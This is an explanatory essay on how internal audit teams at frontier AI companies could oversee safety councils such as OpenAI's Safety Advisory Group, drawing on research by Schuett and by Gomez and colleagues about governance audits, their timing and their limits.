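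Auditors could look for dangerous abilities that staff have never tested, and challenge colleagues who interpret poor results too favorably. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett suggests they could receive complaints from whistleblowers, although this is not their usual role.

The main practical difference between an auditor and a safety council is access. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), internal financial auditors typically have "unfettered access" to the records and people they need. The SAG can ask for more evidence, but it starts with reports that others have written. An auditor could compare those reports with the original test results and see what the writers had left out.

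Schuett noted in an earlier paper that large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft already had internal audit units, although these often neglected AI's risks to society. Google could therefore add AI specialists to an existing department, while a younger company might have to create one.

#### How an audit of a safety council could work

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits cover safety committees, approval steps before a release, and the power to override them. These audits are the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, and their findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models.

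A governance audit can give false reassurance if nobody also checks the technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written policies for managing risks and incidents but suffered a huge data breach in 2017 after failing to fix a known software flaw. An AI developer could likewise hold every required meeting and still approve safeguards that don't work.

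Gomez and colleagues write that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three more could be released before an annual audit arrives. They consider a yearly cycle suitable for governance but also suggest limited reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required approval. They favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outsiders, to protect secrets and still get specialist help.

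*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialized audit team for any government-led project to build AGI, possibly under the project's own inspector general. Inspectors general audit US federal agencies from within, and the Government Accountability Office also examines how agencies spend public money.

The objections to internal audit resemble those to a strong safety council. Auditors take up staff time and can delay a release. Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, and few people know both AI and auditing. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but there is no comparable evidence from AI developers.

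Some checks on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would be simple. An auditor could list every release that the company's framework covered and look for a recommendation dated before it. The auditor could then check whether leadership had followed the advice and whether the file contained the objections that members remembered making. The directors could then learn how often leadership overruled the group, even if no employee complained. Judging whether the recommendations themselves were sound would take much more technical knowledge.
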